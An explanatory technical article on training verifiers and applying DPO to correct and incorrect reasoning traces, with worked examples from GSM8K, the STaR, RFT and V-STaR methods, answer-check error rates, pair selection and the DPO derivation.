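# Learning from correct and incorrect reasoning: training verifiers, and how this relates to direct preference optimisation

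## Reasoning traces, verifiers and preference pairs

A reasoning trace, or solution, is the text a language model writes to solve a problem, with the intermediate steps followed by the final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of new problems when it wrote out the steps, but only 5.2% when it gave just the answer.

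A language model given the same problem several times will produce different solutions, some right and some wrong. If the answer is known, a short program can mark each solution as correct or incorrect, so researchers get thousands of marked solutions without paying anyone to mark them. They can use these to improve the generator, the model that writes the solutions, and to train a verifier, a model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem can also form a preference pair, with the correct one marked as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, learns from such pairs.

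Cobbe and colleagues wrote their paper around GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that they released with it. In one of them, Dean goes to a toy shop with 28 dollars from his mother. He buys 6 toy cars at 2 dollars each and 5 teddy bears at 1 dollar each, and then his mother gives him another 10 dollars. How much does he have left? Two of their models produced these solutions, in outline:

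- Correct: 6 × 2 = 12 for the cars; 5 × 1 = 5 for the bears; 12 + 5 = 17 in total; 28 − 17 = 11; 11 + 10 = 21. Answer: 21.
- Incorrect: 6 × 2 = 12 for the cars; 5 × 1 = 5 for the bears; 12 + 5 = 17 in total; 28 − 17 = 11. Answer: 11.

Every line of the incorrect solution is true. It just stops too early.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and the answer check

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a solution, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole solution is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a problem $x$, a solution $y$ of $T$ tokens and a generator $G$:

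$$\log G(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log G(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A whole solution has a small probability even when each of its tokens has a high one. For example, sixty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.05. This probability does not measure correctness. If Dean's two solutions use the same wording up to the 11, their probabilities differ only because of what follows it. A generator that tends to stop after a subtraction will give the wrong solution the higher probability.

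Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters to make the solutions in a training set more probable. It minimises a loss, which is the negative of the sum above, averaged over the training set. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) write the loss this way in *V-STaR*. SFT on Dean's correct solution raises the probability of each of its tokens, including the "+ 10" after the 11. The loss doesn't include the incorrect solution, whose probability might even rise because it shares most of its text with the correct one.

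The answer check is the program that sorts the solutions. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, here 21, and for code it runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The answer check can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong. For example, a solution that added 6 cars, 5 bears and 10 dollars would also reach 21. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge such false positives in their data. The check also needs the known answer, so it works on training problems but not on a new question from a user. A trained verifier has to judge the solutions to those questions.

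### Self-training on correct solutions

The simplest way to use the labels is to keep the solutions that pass and discard the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this in a loop, with GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, as the generator. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model writes a solution to every training problem. The answer check removes the solutions that fail, SFT on the rest produces a better generator, and that generator attempts the problems again. Each round of SFT starts from the original pretrained model to limit overfitting.

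The loop stalls when the generator stops solving new problems, since a problem without a correct solution adds nothing to the training set. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues use a method they call rationalization. They put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, have the model write a solution that reaches it, and delete the hint before training. How much this helps depends on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without steps, and the hints added an extra 8.5% of the training problems. On GSM8K, it scored 10.7% against 5.8%, but the hints added only 0.5%, and the final training set covered 28.7% of the problems. A plausible reason is that a model can justify a given multiple-choice option much more easily than it can find the arithmetic that leads to a given number.

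Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) drops the loop and samples more solutions per problem. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They then sampled 100 solutions per training problem and removed those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human and generated solutions together. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, about 53 of every 100 solutions passed, but only about 5 were distinct. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when the researchers pooled solutions from four models.

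Variety seems to drive the gain. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA got about 89 of 100 samples right on the training problems, but fewer than 3 of those were distinct, and RFT did not improve its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after).

These scores look low today. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% to 79% on GSM8K for RFT with newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on solutions from a stronger model. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, still describes STaR's cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning as the backbone of self-training on reasoning.

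### The test-time verifier

Cobbe and colleagues took a different approach a year before STaR. They trained the generator briefly with SFT, then stopped updating it and trained a second model on all of the generator's solutions, including the wrong ones.

Their procedure has three steps. They first fine-tune the generator for only two passes over the 7,500 training problems, because its samples become too alike with more training. They then sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label them with the answer check. Finally, they train the verifier, which starts as a copy of the generator, for one pass over the labelled solutions. The verifier is a language model with a small extra output that predicts, after every token, the probability that the solution is correct. Predicting at every token was harder to learn than predicting once at the end, but it overfitted less and eventually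 performed better. Continuing to train the verifier on next-token prediction over correct solutions also improved its scoring.

At test time, the generator produces 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. If compute per token grows in proportion to parameter count, 100 samples from the small model take over three times as much compute as one sample from the large model, not counting the scoring. The verifier did not help when the training set was small.

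The verifier also sometimes chose a wrong solution. On Dean's problem, the small verifier's top choice out of 100 was another solution that ended at 11, while the 175-billion-parameter version chose a correct one.

Three measures keep the generator's contribution apart from the verifier's. Suppose a generator solves Dean's problem one time in five.

- Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct: 20%.
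- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. For ten independent samples it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.
- Best-of-k is the accuracy when the generator writes k solutions and the verifier's top choice counts as the answer.

A perfect verifier would raise best-of-10 accuracy to 89%, and one that chose at random would leave it at 20%. A verifier that gave higher scores to solutions that end at 11 would do worse than no verifier. Pass@k is the upper limit on best-of-k accuracy because a verifier can only select a correct solution that the generator has already written.

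Measuring pass@k takes a little care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting a measured pass@1 into the formula above gives values that are consistently too low. The standard method draws $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and works out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include at least one of them:

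$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

### What discarding incorrect solutions wastes

STaR and RFT lose the most training data on hard problems, where most samples are wrong. If a generator solves a problem with probability $q$, the chance that $k$ samples include a correct solution is $1-(1-q)^k$. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* that this is only about $kq$ for very hard problems. With a success rate of one in a thousand and 16 samples, the chance is 1.6%, so the problem drops out of the training set 98.4% of the time.

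This tilts the data towards easy problems. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set whose makers had filtered sampled solutions in this way. MetaMathQA contained no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The hardest level has the most problems in MATH, but it accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions.

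More sampling is the obvious fix, but its results are mixed. Tong and colleagues sampled hard problems more often and got better results than ordinary filtering. Their generator was a specialised mathematics model that could solve 90% of a set of MATH test problems at least once, given a little over 100 attempts at each. Zelikman and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-J and found that sampling more, and more randomly, made results worse, because the model was then trained on more correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

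The failed attempts contain usable material. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that a solution with a wrong final answer is often a mixture of sound steps and a few bad ones, and Dean's 11 is a good example. Aichberger and colleagues take a failed solution, find an early step where the model was unsure, and have the model write a different step and continue from there. Among problems the model had failed at the first attempt, this solved 37% more than sampling the same number of solutions from scratch. The prompt for the new step includes the known answer, much like STaR's hint, but in a smaller test a version without the answer still did somewhat better than resampling the step.

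Deng and colleagues tested the value of errors more directly. They compared ordinary RFT with training on the same problems and correct solutions, but with selected wrong attempts placed before the correct one, joined by short prompts to reconsider. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, adding the wrong attempts raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks by 6.1 points with 15,000 training examples and by about 3 points with 100,000. The combined examples are longer, so part of the gain could come from the extra text. But when the researchers held the number of wrong attempts fixed, attempts with different wrong answers helped more than attempts that repeated the same one, which suggests that the content of the mistakes matters too.

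If 16 samples of a hard problem include one correct solution, RFT gets one training example, while pairing the correct solution with each incorrect one gives 15 preference pairs. If all 16 are wrong, RFT gets no examples and there are no pairs. Only a verifier that learns from individual labels, like Cobbe and colleagues' model, can use those samples.

### Two uses for the same pairs

DPO came out of work on human preferences, where a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Researchers had usually trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trained the language model to score well on it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the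 reference model, and measures how much each response's probability has changed relative to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one by this measure. For Dean's problem, the answer check replaces the person's choice, making the solution ending in 21 the preferred response and the one ending in 11 the rejected response. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in probability, so it can fall even while both solutions become less probable.

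Hosseini and colleagues combined verifier training with DPO in 2024. Their method, V-STaR, runs a self-training loop in which the generator trains on correct solutions and a verifier trains with DPO on both correct and incorrect ones. This is a slightly odd use of DPO, which was designed for models that write responses, and they also tried the more obvious option of applying it to the generator itself. A separate verifier leaves the generator's samples unchanged, but using it means generating and scoring many samples for every question. Applying DPO to the generator aims to make a correct answer more likely in a single sample, without a verifier, but it changes the model that has to write the solutions.

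## Sampling, labelling and pairing the solutions

A generator can only supply preference pairs if its solutions to a problem differ. The main control on how much they differ is the temperature, T. Before picking each token, the sampling program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one has the other 10%. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same, and at 0.7 they become 96% and 4%. Close to zero, the program always picks the likelier token, so every sample comes out the same.

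Sampling settings vary fairly widely. Hosseini and colleagues drew 16 solutions per problem in each round of V-STaR. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, drew 8 solutions at 0.7. A low temperature usually gives more correct solutions but less variety, and good pairs require variety among both the correct and the incorrect solutions.

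### Which problems yield pairs

Suppose 16 samples contain ten correct solutions and six incorrect ones. Each correct solution can go with each incorrect one, which makes 10 × 6 = 60 pairs. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are incorrect, there are none. For a generator that solves a problem with probability $p$, $k$ independent samples are all correct with probability $p^k$ and all incorrect with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of getting at least one pair is therefore

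$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If the generator solves a problem 70% of the time, 16 samples have about a 99.7% chance of including both a correct and an incorrect solution. If it solves the problem only 2% of the time, the chance falls to about 28%. The chance is just as low for very easy problems, because the generator rarely gets them wrong.

| Success rate | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
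| 2% or 98% | 8% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 75% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The training set is therefore weighted towards problems of middling difficulty, and using every possible pair increases the imbalance. The expected number of pairs is $k(k-1)p(1-p)$. With 16 samples, that is 60 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 4.7 for one with a 2% success rate, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. Taking at most one pair per problem reduces the ratio to less than 4 to 1.

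A generator's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many pairs it will yield. A generator that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has an accuracy of 50% but yields no pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the competition problems in each training batch because the samples for each of those problems were all correct or all incorrect. The yield can also be low outside mathematics. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that judges from screenshots whether an action on a computer worked. Five samples for each of 880 training examples gave only 559 pairs, although the method allows two per example.

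One alternative is to keep sampling until there is at least one correct and one incorrect solution, as *Forward versus Backward* (2026) does. If the generator's success rate is $p$, this takes $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ samples on average, which is about 50 at a success rate of 2% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Sampling would never stop on a problem the generator can't solve, so it needs a limit.

Pairing favours problems with both correct and incorrect sampled solutions, which probably harms a verifier less than a generator. At test time, a verifier can only affect whether the chosen answer is right when the candidates include both correct and incorrect solutions, and such problems are also the ones that tend to yield pairs. But a generator learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn, because all its sampled solutions to them are wrong. Some reinforcement learning methods avoid this by learning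 from incorrect solutions alone.

### Errors in the answer check

The answer check usually has to extract a mathematical answer from a marked place in the solution and put it into a standard form before comparing it with the known answer. Lanchantin and colleagues use Math-Verify, an open-source tool that can treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Rule-based checks rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, they report that at least 99% of the answers the checks accept are right, but that the checks accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. Across four configurations, common checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. The checks do worse when answers take more varied forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that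 they accepted fewer than 60% of the right answers on a broader question set.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a large mathematics collection four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that a popular checker marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were right. The researchers checked 200 of those judgements by hand and disagreed with only one. The checker most often rejected a right answer because that answer or the reference answer contained ordinary language. The next most common causes were differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

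These errors also cause some pairs to be missed. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on hard problems, the checker found no correct solution for 50% of them early in training. With labels from the two language models, the figure was 35%.

Labelling errors affect the pairs that remain. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of accepted solutions have a wrong answer, that 38.5% of rejected solutions have a right one, and that the errors are independent. Then 61% of pairs would have a right answer preferred to a wrong one, as intended. In 38%, both answers would be right, and in only 0.4% would a wrong answer be preferred to a right one. The main danger is therefore the large number of pairs in which the two solutions differ mostly in format. A verifier trained on them could learn to prefer answers that the checker can read.

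A second checker can help, depending on how disagreements are handled. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) labels a solution correct only if Math-Verify and a language model both accept it, and incorrect otherwise. This keeps wrong answers off the preferred side, but it puts every disputed solution on the rejected side, which already has most of the labelling errors. Leaving disputed solutions out, as *Q-Reflector* does, seems better.

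Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, because a program can pass a short list of tests and still be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues label some of V-STaR's solutions with the tests in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer set of tests rejected, though only about half of the disputed programs were wrong on inspection. Some of the programs labelled correct in V-STaR are therefore probably incorrect.

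False positives from flawed reasoning are most likely when there are few answers to choose from. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their data because a model can guess the right option without useful reasoning. They also removed proofs, which an answer check can't verify, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. This left about 261,000 problems.

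In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the labels matter when training a generator with DPO. They built four sets of pairs from one model's solutions to 3,500 problems: correct preferred to incorrect, correct preferred to correct, incorrect to incorrect, and incorrect to correct. Training on any of the four sets raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual order, correct over incorrect, did best.

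Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the answer. This doesn't fully explain the result, because incorrect solutions presumably have worse reasoning on average, so reversing the pairs should reverse that signal too. Part of the gain probably doesn't depend on which solution is better. A verifier's training data still needs accurate labels, since a verifier that learned from reversed pairs would pick out wrong solutions.

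### Duplicates and the choice of pairs

Each duplicate solution creates several duplicate pairs. If only four of the ten correct solutions are distinct, only 24 of the 60 pairs are distinct. Exact copies are easy to remove, but reworded copies are harder. Yuan and colleagues compared the lists of equations, which works for school arithmetic. General measures of text similarity are less dependable. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that they often distinguish poorly between two solutions with the same approach and two with different approaches.

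Published sets of pairs need cleaning as well. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, started with a public set of 3,000 pairs. Removing repeated problems and pairs whose solutions had the same final answer left 1,659. They then added 2,475 pairs by matching existing correct solutions with incorrect ones written by a small model. Errors are easy to produce this way, but a verifier trained on such pairs could learn to tell the two writers apart instead of spotting mistakes. V-STaR has the same risk to a lesser degree, because it includes the original human-written solutions among the correct ones.

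The simplest way to form pairs is at random. Hosseini and colleagues draw theirs from all combinations of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem. Lanchantin and colleagues take one random solution of each kind. They also tried averaging the loss over every possible pair, and saw no substantial change in performance. This makes sense, since 60 pairs from one problem can be built from only 16 different solutions. But they were training a generator on newly sampled solutions, so a verifier trained on a fixed set might still benefit from more pairs.

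The example of Dean's two solutions suggests pairing texts that are as similar as possible. DPO compares the changes in the two solutions' probabilities, so any opening text they share cancels out, and the whole training signal comes from the point where the incorrect solution stops too early. Some researchers go further when training generators and use pairs that are identical up to a particular step. *Self-Explore* (2024) instead pairs each correct solution with the incorrect one at the greatest edit distance, meaning the one that would take the most changes to turn into the correct text. It also uses each solution only once, so ten correct and six incorrect solutions would give six pairs. There isn't much evidence for either approach.

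Other groups choose pairs by score. *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) takes the correct and incorrect solutions with the largest gap in score from a trained critic. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) pairs the responses that a judge model scored highest and lowest. A large gap should reduce label errors, because a good critic would give a fairly high score to a right answer that was marked wrong for its unusual format. But these pairs are easier to tell apart, and a verifier trained only on excellent and hopeless solutions may not learn to catch a mistake like Dean's. The LLM-jp-4 developers also drop pairs in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, since a model could otherwise learn to judge by length.

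There is some evidence that a well-chosen subset of pairs can replace a much larger set. Lee and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of solutions. In each pair, the preferred solution came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in quality gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. This doesn't by itself show that the grading helped, since 5,000 random pairs might have been enough.

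Wu and colleagues favour pairs that the current model confidently ranks the wrong way round. If $p$ is the model's confidence in the right order, their measure of a pair's value is roughly $(1-p)/p$, which is 9 at $p = 0.1$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $p = 0.9$. They recompute the scores during training because the ranking of pairs changed considerably as the model learned. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the selected pairs gave an average of 59.0% over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 56.6% for all pairs and 54.0% for a random subset of the same size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the selected pairs averaged 37.3% over five runs, against 36.1% for all pairs.

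Those experiments trained generators with a relative of DPO that treats each solution separately, so the gains may not carry over to DPO verifiers. When a model confidently disagrees with a label, the label is sometimes wrong, so selecting for such disagreement would also tend to pick out solutions that the answer check mislabelled.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang tried to remove solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The method, Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), adds three automatic checks to the answer check. The first recomputes every calculation it can find in the solution and requires at least 80% of them to be right. The second flags any quantity that changes by more than half between steps that are far apart. The third rejects impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

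Zhang ran five rounds of self-training on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which scored 80.5% at the start. In the first round, the model wrote 8 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, 59,784 in all. Of these, 46,836 had the right answer and 30,983 also passed VSI's other checks, so VSI discarded about 34% of the solutions that an answer check would have kept. After five rounds, accuracy was 91.0% with VSI, 85.8% with the answer check alone and 73.2% with no filter. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH not used in training, accuracy was 51.2% with VSI and 46.2% with the answer check alone.

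Zhang also turned the checks into 4,426 preference pairs. Both solutions in a pair had the right answer, but the preferred one passed every check and the rejected one failed at least one. Adding DPO on these pairs raised the final GSM8K score from 91.0% to 91.2%, a gain well below the one to two points by which Zhang's scores vary between runs. The model seems to have learned the distinction only weakly. By the end, it ranked 63% of the pairs correctly, up from 46%, and the DPO loss was 0.684, compared with 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the model is identical to its reference model.

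The results for the filter are much stronger, but it still lets some errors through. A solution can pass with one in five of its calculations wrong. If the program can't find any calculations, the solution passes the arithmetic check automatically, which happened with about 22% of the right-answer solutions in the first round. VSI also misses errors in how a solution sets up the problem, such as adding toys to dollars to reach Dean's 21.

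Some of the rejections may be close to random. Of the solutions with the right answer, 84.1% passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the check for impossible values. If failures on the three checks were unrelated, about 67% would pass all three, and 66% did. Solutions with generally poor reasoning should fail several checks, but there is little sign of that. But the checks may catch different kinds of mistake, and Zhang estimated from an audit of 100 rejected solutions that fewer than 4% of rejections were unjustified.

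### Preferences among correct solutions

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, also built pairs from correct solutions alone, but ranked the solutions by the generator's uncertainty. At each token they measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible. They divided each solution into 32 stretches and averaged the entropy within each. They gave higher scores to solutions whose entropy varied widely overall but changed smoothly from one stretch to the next, a pattern that earlier work had linked to successful reasoning.

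For the DPO experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each of 706 past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers removed wrong, unfinished and duplicate solutions. They then paired the highest-scoring solution to each problem with the lowest-scoring one if their scores differed enough, which gave 413 pairs. As a control, they randomly picked two correct solutions to each of the same problems and randomly labelled one of them as preferred. Both runs started from a model that had already been trained with SFT on the solutions in the pairs.

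Averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks, the original model scored 25.9%, the random pairs gave 27.8% and the scored pairs gave 29.0%. The scored pairs' 1.25-point advantage over random pairs has a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 3.47, so it could easily be chance. The random pairs contain no information about quality, so their gain over the original model presumably came from the earlier SFT. A few problems can also shift the average, because two of the four benchmarks have only 63 problems between them.

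The same scores worked better as weights for SFT. Gwak and Ritter trained the model on 2,967 correct solutions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The model reached 29.5%, compared with 27.6% when all solutions counted equally. The interval for that difference, 0.44 to 3.44 points, excludes zero.

It isn't clear what the score measures. When a language model graded correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, it tended to rate the highest-scoring ones below correct solutions chosen at random. Solutions selected using a rival score, which measured the generator's confidence, got better ratings, but DPO on pairs from that score reached only 26.8%, less than the random control. Solutions with better ratings therefore didn't make better training data here, at least for a generator. Pairs of correct solutions could only supplement ordinary pairs in training a verifier, because they contain no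 examples of the wrong answers it has to reject.

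## Training a verifier with the DPO loss

Training a verifier on preference pairs requires a score for each solution and a loss that falls as the correct solution's score rises relative to the incorrect one's. DPO provides both. Rafailov and colleagues derived its score, the implicit reward, from the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The derivation explains why DPO can train a verifier and where it is likely to go wrong.

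### From a reward to a loss

RLHF starts from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the solution $y$ to the problem $x$ is. The goal is a model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the solutions that $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same solutions. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Researchers usually learn the reward from limited data, so it becomes unreliable on text unlike that data, and the penalty keeps the model away from such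 text. The penalty also stops the model from generating the same high-reward solution every time.

This problem has an exact answer. For a single problem $x$, the expression above is equal to

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible solution, which makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model.

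The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model solves Dean's problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The best model then solves it 40% of the time with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$ and 99.98% with $\beta=0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

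$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons from 1952, links rewards to preferences. It gives the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ as $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as it depends only on the problem and is the same for both solutions.

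The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable model $\pi$ and adjusts its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained $\pi$ drops a condition. In the derivation, $\pi^*$ was the solution to a penalised problem, but the trained $\pi$ can be any model that makes the loss small. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces practical differences between DPO and RLHF to the missing condition.

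The cancellation also means that a DPO verifier's scores are comparable only between solutions to the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best model if the difference between them depends only on the problem, so training on preference pairs can't distinguish them. A score of zero means that a solution is as probable as it was under the reference model, not that it has a 50% chance of being correct. The verifier can pick the best of several solutions to a problem, but a fixed threshold would be a poor way to decide whether to accept a single one.

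The same paper proves that the implicit reward can represent any reward, up to such a problem-dependent amount, if the model can take on any probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites recent work on how limits on the model can make the true reward unreachable. This could matter for V-STaR, which trains its verifiers by updating only small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters.

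### The loss as a verifier's objective

Hosseini and colleagues start V-STaR's verifier as a copy of the generator they fine-tuned on the original training solutions, and use the same generator as the reference model. Every implicit reward therefore starts at zero, and the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.693. They justify using DPO by comparing it with the way Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier, which used one loss for predicting correctness and another for continuing to predict the next token. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that DPO covers both, because comparing solutions replaces the first loss and staying close to the reference model replaces the second.

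The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, shows how the verifier learns. Writing $a$ for the correct solution's implicit reward and $b$ for the incorrect one's, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(b-a)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the correct solution's probability and lowers the incorrect one's. The weight $\sigma(b-a)$ is the probability the verifier currently gives to the wrong order. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, falls to 0.27 when the correct solution leads by 1, and rises to 0.73 when it trails by 1. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the verifier gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

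In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary reward model, which has an added output for the score, can train on the same pairs with the same loss as DPO. It differs from DPO's implicit reward model only in how it computes the score. The implicit reward model needs no extra output, but raising a solution's score also raises the model's probability of writing it.

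Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO verifier can learn to recognise correct solutions without becoming good at writing them, which may be harder. A model can score every correct solution at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if its total probability of writing a correct solution is no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. That factor is about 22,000 for $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, so if the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the verifier need succeed no more than once in about 45,000.

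They also tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for a version with an added output, but it failed to write a single valid route. This shows that a model can learn to recognise valid routes without being able to write them, though this is one narrow task, and implicit rewards often do worse than added outputs on unfamiliar wording.

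### One pair in numbers

This example compares a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, with $\beta=0.1$. The numbers below are invented but would fit Dean's two solutions. The incorrect solution stops a step early, so it has fewer tokens and starts out more probable.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −37 | −25 |
| Log-probability after training | −40 | −38 |
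| Change (log-ratio) | −3 | −13 |
| Implicit reward | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The correct solution's implicit reward is now 1.0 higher than the incorrect one's, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$. But both solutions have become less probable, the correct one by a factor of about 20 and the incorrect one by a factor of about 440,000.

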